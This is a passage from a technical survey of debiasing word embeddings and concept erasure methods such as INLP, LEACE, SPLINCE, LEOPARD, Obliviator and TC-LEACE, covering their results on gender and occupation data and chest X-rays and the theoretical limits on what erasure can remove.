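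| Test | Word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

For the last two rows, Gonen and Goldberg measured the share of a word's nearest neighbours that were closer to "he" than to "she" in the original vectors. The table gives the correlation between this share and the word's own original projection. The correlation fell only a little after debiasing, so the projection that debiasing removed can still largely be inferred from a word's neighbours. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

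Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the two methods are "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". They worry less about analogies than about software such as a résumé classifier, which could learn from biased hiring decisions to favour words from the masculine cluster without using any explicitly gendered word. They didn't build such a classifier, but their results show that the embeddings still contain the information it would need.

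Clusters can survive even when the subtraction works as intended. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, subtraction gives the same result as training on text in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each chosen pair. The vectors must reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly and keep their original lengths, and the subtraction must remove every direction that the pair differences span, not just the main one. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than "policewoman", or the reverse, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the clusters. But even a complete list of pairs would not have to separate "nurse" from "receptionist", because the definition of unbiased text doesn't restrict how often those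 two words share contexts.

### Attempts to break up the clusters

Removing more directions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) subtracted principal components of the pair differences one at a time from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first subtraction brought the average projection of neutral words close to zero. Association test scores changed slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose again. Each additional subtraction moved the vectors further from their original positions and tended to change more of their neighbours.

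Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Double-Hard Debias*, 2020) suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. Their method therefore removes one more direction before hard debiasing. They tested each principal component of the vectors and chose the one whose removal led to the lowest k-means accuracy. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

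Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, looked for a better gender direction. They took the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "he" and the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "she", and removed the first principal component of the combined set. In some versions, they first transformed the whole space with a nonlinear method meant to flatten curved structures that could help a nonlinear classifier. The table shows k-means accuracy for 500 words per gender and the coreference gap in F1 points. The gaps can be compared only within each team's results, because the two teams used different coreference systems.

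| Team | Treatment of GloVe | K-means accuracy | Coreference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | 100% | 29.0 |
| | Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 19.7 |
| | Double-hard debiasing | 55.5% | 7.7 |
| Du and Joseph | Flattening only | 100% | 17.9 |
| | Cluster-based direction | 53% | 18.4 |
| | Flattening, hard debiasing | 91.5% | 13.6 |
| | Flattening, cluster-based direction | 55.6% | 13.9 |

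Both new methods nearly eliminate the clusters that k-means can find. This is partly by design, since Wang and colleagues chose their extra direction by its k-means accuracy, and Du and Joseph derived theirs from the same kind of words that they tested. Gender information may also remain when k-means accuracy is low, because it may no longer be the largest difference between the words. Removing only the cluster-based direction left k-means accuracy at 53%, but a nonlinear classifier still guessed the original lean correctly 80% of the time. Flattening the space first reduced the classifier's accuracy to 51.8%.

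The clusters don't predict the coreference gap either. In Du and Joseph's results, the gap was slightly smaller when the clusters remained at 91.5% than when they had almost disappeared. Double-hard debiasing reduced both the clustering and the gap, and the average F1 score on these sentences stayed about the same as with untreated GloVe. But the association of male and female names with career and family words still had an effect size of 1.53, compared with 1.55 after ordinary hard debiasing and 1.81 originally.

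Stronger methods can also damage the vectors. A classifier of IMDB film reviews was right 68.5% of the time with the flattened, cluster-debiased vectors, down from 80.9%, although accuracy on a set of shorter reviews hardly changed. Du and Joseph warn against a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which researchers fix one bias score after another, and recommend more tests on finished systems.

How much clustering remains also depends on details of the procedure. Wang and colleagues measured 74.3% for hard-debiased word2vec, while Gonen and Goldberg found 92.5% with the same number of words. Part of the difference may be that Wang and colleagues skipped a step used by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who first rescaled the vectors to length 1.

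Another approach changes the training text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, swapped gendered words in a random half of the documents and retrained word2vec. They also swapped first names, pairing 2,500 male names with female names that were about as common and as strongly associated with one gender. A measure of how well the clusters matched gender fell by 58% for news text and 39% for Wikipedia, but a classifier could still predict the original gender lean of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. This fits the earlier finding that relations between words can remain after their direct co-occurrences are deleted.

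Swapping did less harm to legitimate gender relations than subtraction did. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the untreated news vectors had an error rate of 9.3%. The best version of hard debiasing raised it to 27.1%, while swapping lowered it slightly. *OSCaR* (2020) also objects to aggressive removal and proposes making the gender and occupation directions perpendicular instead of deleting gender.

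### Prejudice or ordinary meaning

A perfectly fair embedding would still contain some of these clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean towards men but are similar for reasons other than gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues say the same of "engineer" and "car". George, Chew and Needell (2023) note in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that it is unclear how dispersed stereotyped words should be. A k-means accuracy of 50% is therefore not an obvious target.

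The choice of test words makes the 92.5% harder to interpret. Gonen and Goldberg's feminine words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", while the masculine ones include "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp". An algorithm that only separated clothing and childcare from sport would also score well. Repeating the test within one topic, such as hospital jobs, would be more informative. If the jobs still divided by their original gender lean, subject matter would be a less likely explanation.

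Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a score for how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender. It is the share of their cosine that disappears when one neutralises both:

β = (original cosine − cosine after neutralising) / original cosine

β was 67% for "softball" and "receptionist", and −1% for "softball" and "pitcher". Kumar and colleagues use this score to identify neighbours that are close mainly because of gender, and then push them apart. But β can be large because the original cosine is small. If two words have a cosine of 0.06 and projections of 0.2 each, β is 65%, although removing the gender direction changes the cosine by only 0.04. β also measures only the similarity that lies along the gender direction. For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the toy space, it is −4%, so it can't account for the cluster that remains.

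George and colleagues instead ask how often two words would occur together if gender were balanced. Suppose that "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and that texts describe male engineers as handsome three times as often as female ones. If the rate for women is p, the overall rate is ⅔ × 3p + ⅓ × p = 7p/3. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, the overall rate would be 2p, which is six sevenths of 7p/3. The gender imbalance among engineers therefore accounts for one seventh of the link between "engineer" and "handsome", and the rest would remain without it.

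They applied this correction to the word counts before training GloVe. The median effect size linking stereotyped professions to stereotyped adjectives fell from 1.14 to 0.81, while swapping gendered words in the text reduced it only to 1.03. Some of the remaining association could reflect ordinary meaning, but a further experiment suggests the correction is also incomplete. George and colleagues added 32,000 sentences about "he" or "she" with invented adjectives and nouns. In these sentences, an adjective and a noun are statistically independent once the pronoun is known, so the whole association between them comes from gender. A perfect correction would have removed it, but the median effect size fell only from 2.00 to 1.41.

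The calculation also requires judging which links are acceptable. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) makes this explicit by treating every influence of gender on a word as a problem unless it passes through a "resolving" variable that justifies it. A shared workplace might justify the closeness of "nurse" and "receptionist". It is more debatable whether physical strength justifies a link between "man" and "firefighter", and we can't decide that from word counts.

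In a system that ranks people, a cluster's effect matters more than its origin. "Softball" on a résumé can hint that the applicant is a woman, even if the word's position in the space reflects only who plays the sport. A classifier trained on past hiring decisions could use that hint as easily as a hint that came from prejudice.

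## Erasing an attribute from the whole representation

Hard debiasing removes a direction derived from a few chosen word pairs, and a classifier can still work out gender from the rest of the vector. Concept erasure starts from the classifier instead. It changes the vectors until no classifier of a given kind can read the attribute from them, and otherwise changes them as little as possible. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to find the function r that minimises

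average of |r(x) − x|²

on the condition that no predictor of the given kind can guess the attribute z from r(x) better than a constant guess would. The methods differ mainly in which predictors this condition covers. The earlier ones cover only linear predictors, which multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results.

### Removing what a linear classifier finds

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then subtracts each vector's projection onto the direction given by the classifier's weights. That classifier can no longer predict gender from the changed vectors, but a new one might, so INLP repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than always predicting the larger group. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

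A linear classifier could tell masculine-leaning GloVe vectors from feminine-leaning ones with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds reduced this to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from pairs such as she–he reduced it only to 80.7%, so gender is spread over many directions that people wouldn't think to list. After 35 rounds, the classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, and k-means clusters no longer matched gender, but a small neural network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy.

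Running that many rounds can also remove unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a simpler alternative, mean projection, which removes only the direction between the two groups' average vectors. It stopped linear classifiers from recovering the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although INLP did better on WEAT.

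R-LACE, a 2022 method from an overlapping team, chooses all the directions at once through a game between a projection P and a classifier with weights θ:

max over P, min over θ: average prediction loss of θ on Px

The program adjusts the classifier to lower the loss and the projection to raise it. At the exact solution, no other projection that removes the same number of directions would give the best linear classifier a higher loss. But the program searches for that solution step by step, so it can stop before reaching it.

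### Equal group means

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with a proof that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. A representation that meets this condition is called linearly guarded.

When the loss is convex, as the usual losses are, replacing each vector with its group's average never raises a linear predictor's average loss. If the groups have equal averages, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess. This means no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess on the original vectors. Conversely, if the averages differ, tilting a constant predictor slightly along the difference lowers the standard cross-entropy loss.

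Equal averages also mean that the attribute has zero covariance with every number in the vector. With the condition in this form, the optimisation problem has an exact solution:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W whitens the vectors, making their coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. P projects onto the whitened directions that vary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of the vector that is linearly related to the attribute.

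A small example shows why whitening helps. Let gender g and topic t each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the vector be (g + t, t).

| Gender | Topic | Original vector | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

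Mean projection and LEACE both hide gender. Mean projection sets the first number in the representation to zero, which also removes the information about topic that the number held. LEACE uses the second number to work out what the first would be without gender. LEACE changes the representation less, with an average squared change of 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

### Gender and occupation in biographies

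The standard test data for these methods is Bias in Bios, a collection of nearly 400,000 short web biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Each biography is labeled with the subject's gender and one of 28 occupations. About 54% of the subjects are men, and about 30% are professors. A classifier predicts the occupation from the biography's vector. For each occupation, researchers calculate the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap in the table is the root mean square of these 28 differences. Both studies used vectors from BERT.

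| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, classifier retrained | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, before refitting the classifier | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, after refitting the classifier | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

INLP trained 300 classifiers here, on vectors of only 768 numbers, which helps explain its greater loss of accuracy.

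Refitting the classifier on the LEACE vectors brought back most of the gap, even though a linear classifier still could not predict gender from them. This is probably because the guarantee applies to all the biographies together, while the gap compares men and women within each occupation. Among nurses alone, for example, the average vectors of men and women can still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained the gender classifier in each round on a single randomly chosen occupation, which may be why their gap stayed low after retraining.

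### Keeping the task signal

Erasing gender can also remove information about occupation, because the two are correlated. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose a method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), that protects a chosen task label. If Σ_xz is the covariance of the vectors with the attribute and Σ_xy their covariance with the task label, the erasure matrix M has to satisfy two conditions:

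M Σ_xz = 0 and M Σ_xy = Σ_xy

The first is LEACE's condition, and the second preserves the linear link to the task. The matrix that meets both with the least change to the vectors is

M = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

The columns of U span the whitened directions orthogonal to those linked to the attribute. The columns of V span the space onto which M projects the whitened vectors, which includes the directions linked to the task. The formula fails if the attribute and the task share a whitened direction.

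Often the second condition makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if one retrains a linear classifier afterwards without a penalty on large weights. The table of four vectors shows why. Mean projection leaves (0, t) and LEACE leaves (t, t), but a linear classifier can compute the same scores from either. SPLINCE can help only if the classifier stays fixed or its training penalises large weights.

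To test training with such a penalty, they had a classifier identify professors in Bias in Bios. They progressively strengthened the link between being a professor and being male in the training data, but removed it from the test data. The stronger the link, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

Holstege and colleagues also tested a fixed model, Llama 2 7B, by measuring whether it continued sentences about professions with "he" or "she". Before erasure, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. LEACE and SPLINCE both reduced this factor to about 0.8, close to the neutral value of 1. For factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress", the factor was 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore kept the legitimate signal but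 exaggerated it. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing the task's covariance can distort the vectors.

### What nonlinear models can still read

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the members of one group are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the members of a second, equally large group are all at its centre. Both groups have the average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But x² + y² is 1 for every member of the first group and 0 for every member of the second, so a classifier that can square its inputs can tell the groups apart perfectly.

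Even a straight line can partly separate the two groups. If it passes just to the right of the centre, nearly half the ring lies to its right and everyone else lies to its left. Labelling only the people to the right of the line as ring members is correct for almost 75% of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses rather than the number of correct labels. The same effect could appear in a search system. If the query vector points to the right, both groups have an average dot product of 0, but the top quarter of the ranking consists entirely of ring members.

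One remedy is to add x² + y² to each vector as a third number. The group averages then differ, and a linear method can remove the difference. Kernel methods do this with many extra features at once. A kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two such extended vectors without writing them out. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²)

R-LACE and other linear methods have kernel versions. But as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, these guard only against classifiers that are linear in the kernel's feature space. A classifier that is nonlinear in that space can still recover the attribute. *LEACE* also notes that erasure fitted with one kernel doesn't carry over well to others.

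### Matching whole distributions

A stricter approach is to make the groups' entire distributions the same. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference between two groups by adding the average kernel similarity within each group and subtracting twice the average similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for the orthogonal projection that minimises it, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A "cascaded" version first equalises the groups' means with a variant of LEACE.

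A projection is linear, so it can only remove dimensions from a space, not bend it. In the ring example, projecting onto any line leaves one group spread out and the other at a single point, so LEOPARD would have to delete both dimensions to hide which group each point belongs to.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a neural network, which can bend the space. It minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly the vectors depend on the attribute. For n people, the estimate is

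HSIC = (1/n²) × Σ K_ij L_ij

summed over all i and j. K_ij is the kernel similarity of the vectors of persons i and j, and L_ij is the similarity of their attributes, for example 1 if they have the same gender and 0 if not. Both tables are first centred, so that every row and column averages zero. HSIC is high when people with similar vectors tend to have the same attribute. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent, in which case no classifier of any kind can read the attribute.

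Suppose one group has two people on opposite sides of the ring, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other has two people at the centre. The groups have the same average position, and HSIC is 0 when similarity is measured with dot products. With a Gaussian kernel and 2σ² = 1, HSIC is 0.097, so it detects the difference between the groups.

Obliviator works in rounds. It trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the output strongly dependent on the original vectors and, if available, on the task labels. It then selects functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute and are most closely linked to the information worth keeping, and starts the next round from those. The last steps take the longest: for BERT's biography vectors, without occupation labels, reducing the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds,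 while reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

Whether an erasure looks complete also depends on the classifier used to test it. In the GloVe experiment, the neural network recovered gender 85.0% of the time, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. When Akbari and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method, neural networks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. The neural networks did about as well after a further transformation of the same vectors, so the vectors had still contained the information. Akbari and colleagues therefore run ten classifiers and report the highest accuracy.

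### How much occupation accuracy survives

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that use neural networks to spread out the vectors within each group. The table shows how accurately small neural networks could predict gender and occupation from BERT's vectors for the biographies.

| Method | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
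| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Random guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Removing the last two points of gender accuracy with LEOPARD lowered occupation accuracy by 11 points. The gender figures may also be too low. Akbari and colleagues found with their stricter test that even the best of the older methods, which included FaRM and KRaM, left gender accuracy about 8 points above chance on BERT's vectors.

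In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) presented a simpler design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. One network, the encoder e, turns the original vector x into an erased vector. A second, the decoder d, receives the erased vector together with the attribute c and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

average of |x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

where λ sets how much weight erasure gets. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the erased vector doesn't need to contain it. In the example with gender and topic, an encoder that outputs only t would be ideal, since the decoder can rebuild (g + t, t) from t and g.

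Simai and colleagues ran their method, without occupation labels, on vectors from four language models and compared it with Obliviator. The table shows the occupation accuracy that remained when gender accuracy was roughly equal for the two methods. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without occupation labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Occupation, new method | Occupation, Obliviator |
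|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The new method kept more occupation accuracy with every model. The rows are harder to compare with one another because gender accuracy with Llama was still about 9 points above chance.

Akbari and colleagues also found better trade-offs with DeepSeek and Llama than with BERT. They suggest that the loss of accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. The differences between models support the idea that the loss reflects what each model has learned, but gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies whichever model encodes them.

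This correlation also limits the new method's guarantee. Simai and colleagues proved that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and the erased vector is independent of the attribute, then no classifier can read the attribute, and the erased vector keeps as much information about x as any independent version could. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this state, and it assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. In a simulation with three hidden factors, they made one factor increasingly correlated with the attribute. The attribute stayed unreadable and the other two factors survived almost intact, but information about the correlated factor gradually disappeared. Occupation is partly correlated with gender, so erasing gender completely from the biographies has to remove some information about occupation too.

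## What erasure provably cannot do

Several theorems limit what can remain in a vector after erasure, whatever the method. Some are mild in theory but have serious effects in practice, and some that sound severe rule out only very ambitious guarantees.

### How much information has to go

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a randomly chosen item X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

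A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely words has 3 bits. H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning A. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X.

Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much an erased vector Z can retain about the original vector X if it reveals nothing about an attribute A. They start from a general rule:

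I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X)

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so Z can't add anything about A for someone who already has X. The remaining term can't exceed H(X|A), which gives the bound

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

They assume that there are finitely many possible vectors, more than the attribute has values, and that each vector occurs in only one group. The vector therefore determines the attribute, so H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A), and the smallest possible loss is H(A). For an attribute with two equally common values, that is one bit. A vocabulary of 10,000 equally common words, half in each group, has an entropy of 13.3 bits, of which 12.3 can survive. If the groups share some vectors, the minimum loss is smaller.

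An eraser reaches the bound only if the erased vector and the attribute together are enough to recover the original vector. This requires every vector in one group to have an equally likely counterpart in every other group. When the groups don't match, Chowdhury and colleagues map them to a common distribution partly at random, which still hides the attribute but loses more information. For real embeddings, they also have to estimate the distributions from samples.

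One bit is the most information that the answer to a yes-or-no question can contain. If all the qualified applicants in a dataset belonged to one group and all the unqualified ones to the other, perfect erasure of group membership would remove exactly the information needed to predict who is qualified.

An eraser can also keep as many bits as possible and still be useless for search, because those bits don't have to preserve neighbourhoods. Suppose the four occupations in the toy space are equally common and the attribute is their original gender lean. An eraser could give nurse and captain one vector, and receptionist and engineer another. This hides which way each word used to lean and reduces two bits to one, which is the best possible result. But a search for "nurse" would return "captain" as readily as "nurse" itself, and "receptionist" might be far away. When the words in each group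 are equally likely, any one-to-one pairing reaches the bound, even a random one. As Simai and colleagues note, mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the vectors, whereas search depends on their distances.

### Erasing overall or within each task label

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a conflict that also affects linear erasers. Their concern is privacy, as when a hospital wants to share image embeddings for one diagnosis without revealing other facts about its patients. They distinguish erasing an attribute across the whole population, as LEACE does, from erasing it among people with the same task label.

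The proof is short. Suppose the task is to recognise qualified applicants, and a linear score depends on an applicant's group only through qualification. It averages q for qualified people and u for unqualified people in both groups. If a share π of a group is qualified, the group's average score is u + π(q − u). The averages of groups 1 and 2 therefore differ by

β × (q − u), where β = π₁ − π₂

Global erasure requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so this product must be zero. Either β is zero, which means the groups are equally qualified, or q equals u, which means the score doesn't separate qualified from unqualified people on average.

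For example, suppose 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 2 are qualified, and that in both groups qualified people average a score of 1 and unqualified people average 0. The groups average 0.75 and 0.25. One way to equalise these averages and keep the task signal is to add 0.5 to every score in group 2. Both groups then average 0.75, but people with the same qualification status now score differently depending on their group. Unqualified people, for instance, average 0.5 in group 2 and 0 in group 1.

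Stronger erasure doesn't help. If the erased vector is completely independent of the group, the same argument applies to any function of the score, linear or not. This is the established conflict between independence and separation in fair classification. For a yes-or-no decision, independence is demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates in all groups. Separation is equalized odds, which requires that equally qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group. An informative decision can't satisfy both if the groups are not equally qualified.

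In the biographies, for example, if women are nurses more often than men are and a linear classifier can still recognise nurses after LEACE, some linear trace of gender must remain among the nurses, among everyone else, or both. The same is true of SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the task signal.

### Which comparisons suffer

To calculate the cost, He and colleagues use the AUROC, the probability that a random person with the task label scores higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The two people may come from the same group or from different groups. If all scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the AUROC within each group is Φ(t), then the shift that global erasure forces gives cross-group values of

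Φ((1 − β)t) and Φ((1 + β)t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 within groups corresponds to t = 1.28. With β = 0.5, the cross-group values are Φ(0.64) = 0.74 and Φ(1.92) = 0.97.

In the example, the 0.74 applies to comparisons of qualified members of group 1 with unqualified members of group 2. The qualified person is ranked lower in 26% of these comparisons, but in only 3% when the groups are reversed. If the groups are equally large, 56% of all comparisons are of the first kind, where accuracy falls, and only 6% are of the second, where it rises, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

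### Evidence from faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photos with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". They used 85 pairs of labels and four image encoders, including CLIP, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. Computed only from embeddings before erasure, the formula predicted the cross-group loss in AUROC to within about 0.003 on average. The loss was small for linear classifiers, at 0.011 to 0.014, but it was 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of the pairs with the strongest associations, where β averaged 0.23. Neural networks lost at most about 0.003 even on those pairs.

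After LEACE, an attacker who knew the task label could still infer the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. The conflict described by the theorem explains little of this, because neural networks did about as well without the label, and LEACE guarantees protection only against linear attackers. A linear attacker who knew the label, which is a closer test of the theorem, reached only 0.58 on CLIP's embeddings and 0.62 on the strongly associated pairs.

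The second test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which treats it. A pneumothorax is visible in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is 0.77. The table shows AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE as an alternative.

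| What the classifier or attacker predicts | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

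LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from cross-group comparisons. The drop was largest for patients whose pneumothorax had already been treated with a tube. AUROC for distinguishing them from patients with neither a tube nor a pneumothorax fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Some of the lost accuracy matters little, because a classifier that relies on tubes detects the treatment instead of the disease.

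The LEACE embeddings would have passed a common privacy check, because an attacker with the embedding alone reached an AUROC of 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could still infer whether a patient had the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Only a small part of this leakage follows from the theorem. When He and colleagues excluded sampling error by fitting LEACE on the same embeddings it was meant to protect, linear attackers reached 0.56 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.53 among those with one.

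Another method, orthogonalisation, uses each patient's known attribute to subtract the average difference between the groups. It made the leak worse, raising a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.88 to 0.94. The applicant example shows why. Subtracting 0.5 from everyone in group 1 equalises the groups' overall averages but creates a gap among qualified people, who averaged 1 in both groups before and now average 0.5 in group 1.

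### Task-conditional erasure and its price

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) erases the attribute separately within each task label. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary with the attribute among people who have the label, finds the corresponding direction among people who don't, and removes both with LEACE's formula. An engineer needs to know the attribute and the label to fit the eraser, but not to apply it to new embeddings. In the example, the average would stay at 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people in both groups.

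The price is that the attribute remains visible in the population as a whole. The covariance of the erased vector with the attribute is

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) × its covariance with the task label

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of people with the attribute among those who have the label and those who don't. This is exactly the link that the label itself implies. It explains why TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE in the table when the attacker has only the embedding (0.857 compared with 0.804), although the two are about equal among patients with the same diagnosis.

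On the X-rays, TC-LEACE cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It also did better than LEACE on images without a tube, so the gain doesn't come only from preserving the shortcut. On CelebA, it removed about two thirds of the cross-group loss in the strongly associated pairs. But across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant on the test that He and colleagues fixed in advance. For weakly associated pairs, TC-LEACE was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one.

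It also needs enough examples of every combination of attribute and label, and only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax. Like LEACE, it doesn't stop neural networks from recovering the attribute.

### What carries over from privacy to fairness

The theorem applies unchanged to fairness because it concerns only group averages and task labels. Global linear erasure corresponds loosely to demographic parity, and task-conditional erasure corresponds loosely to equalized odds. The match is not exact because two groups with the same average score can still have different error rates at a given cut-off. The cost formula also applies, provided the scores are roughly normal with similar spreads.

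A doctor who receives the embeddings is entitled to the diagnosis and whatever it implies, so it is acceptable for them to reveal what the task label reveals. That reasoning does not automatically apply to hiring, where the label may record biased past decisions and TC-LEACE would preserve that bias as part of the task. The leakage figures don't carry over to hiring either, because they measure what an attacker can infer about people, not how a system treats them.

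The better choice therefore depends on why the groups' labels differ. He et al. suggest that erasing race or sex globally from medical embeddings would also suppress real differences in how common a disease is in each group. That is a good argument for task-conditional erasure in diagnosis, but a weak one where the labels differ because of discrimination.

### The minimum error under demographic parity

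Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on the cost of demographic parity. Suppose a classifier selects the same share s of two groups in which the shares of qualified people are p₁ and p₂. In each group, the error rate has to be at least the distance between s and the share of qualified people. Adding the two gives

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − s| + |p₂ − s| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

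No choice of embedding can avoid this, and at least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more. In the example where 75% of one group and 25% of the other are qualified, the two error rates must add up to at least 50%.

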